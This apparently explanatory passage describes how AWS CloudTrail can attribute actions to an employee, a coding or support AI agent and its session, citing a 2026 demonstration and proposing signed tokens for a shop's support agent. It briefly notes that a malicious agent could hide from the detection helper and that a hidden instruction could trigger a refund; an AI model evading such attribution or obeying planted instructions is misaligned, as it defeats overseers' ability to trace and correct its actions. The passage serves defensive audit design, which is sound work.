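When an employee signs in through AWS's IAM Identity Center and an application passes their identity along, CloudTrail stores the employee's identifier in the log entry's OnBehalfOf field, according to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*.

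Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, used a newer version of this feature to record the agent as well, in a demonstration with coding agents on engineers' laptops. A helper program detects whether an agent started it, and a login service puts the answer in a signed token. The resulting CloudTrail entry includes the engineer, the agent and the agent's session, so a company could trace a deleted storage bucket to one session. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because a malicious agent could hide from the helper program.

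The shop is better off because its website already identifies the support agent as the source of every request. Its login service could presumably put the customer and conversation identifiers in the signed token, where a compromised agent couldn't alter them. A session name chosen by the agent's code would be less reliable, and AWS's sample code for customer-specific credentials uses the same name for everyone.

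An entry like this would show which conversation led to a refund, but not whether the customer, a hidden instruction or a model error caused it. To find out, an investigator would have to read the model's input. Bedrock's optional invocation logs keep every prompt and response, including customers' names and addresses, so the shop should let very few people open them.
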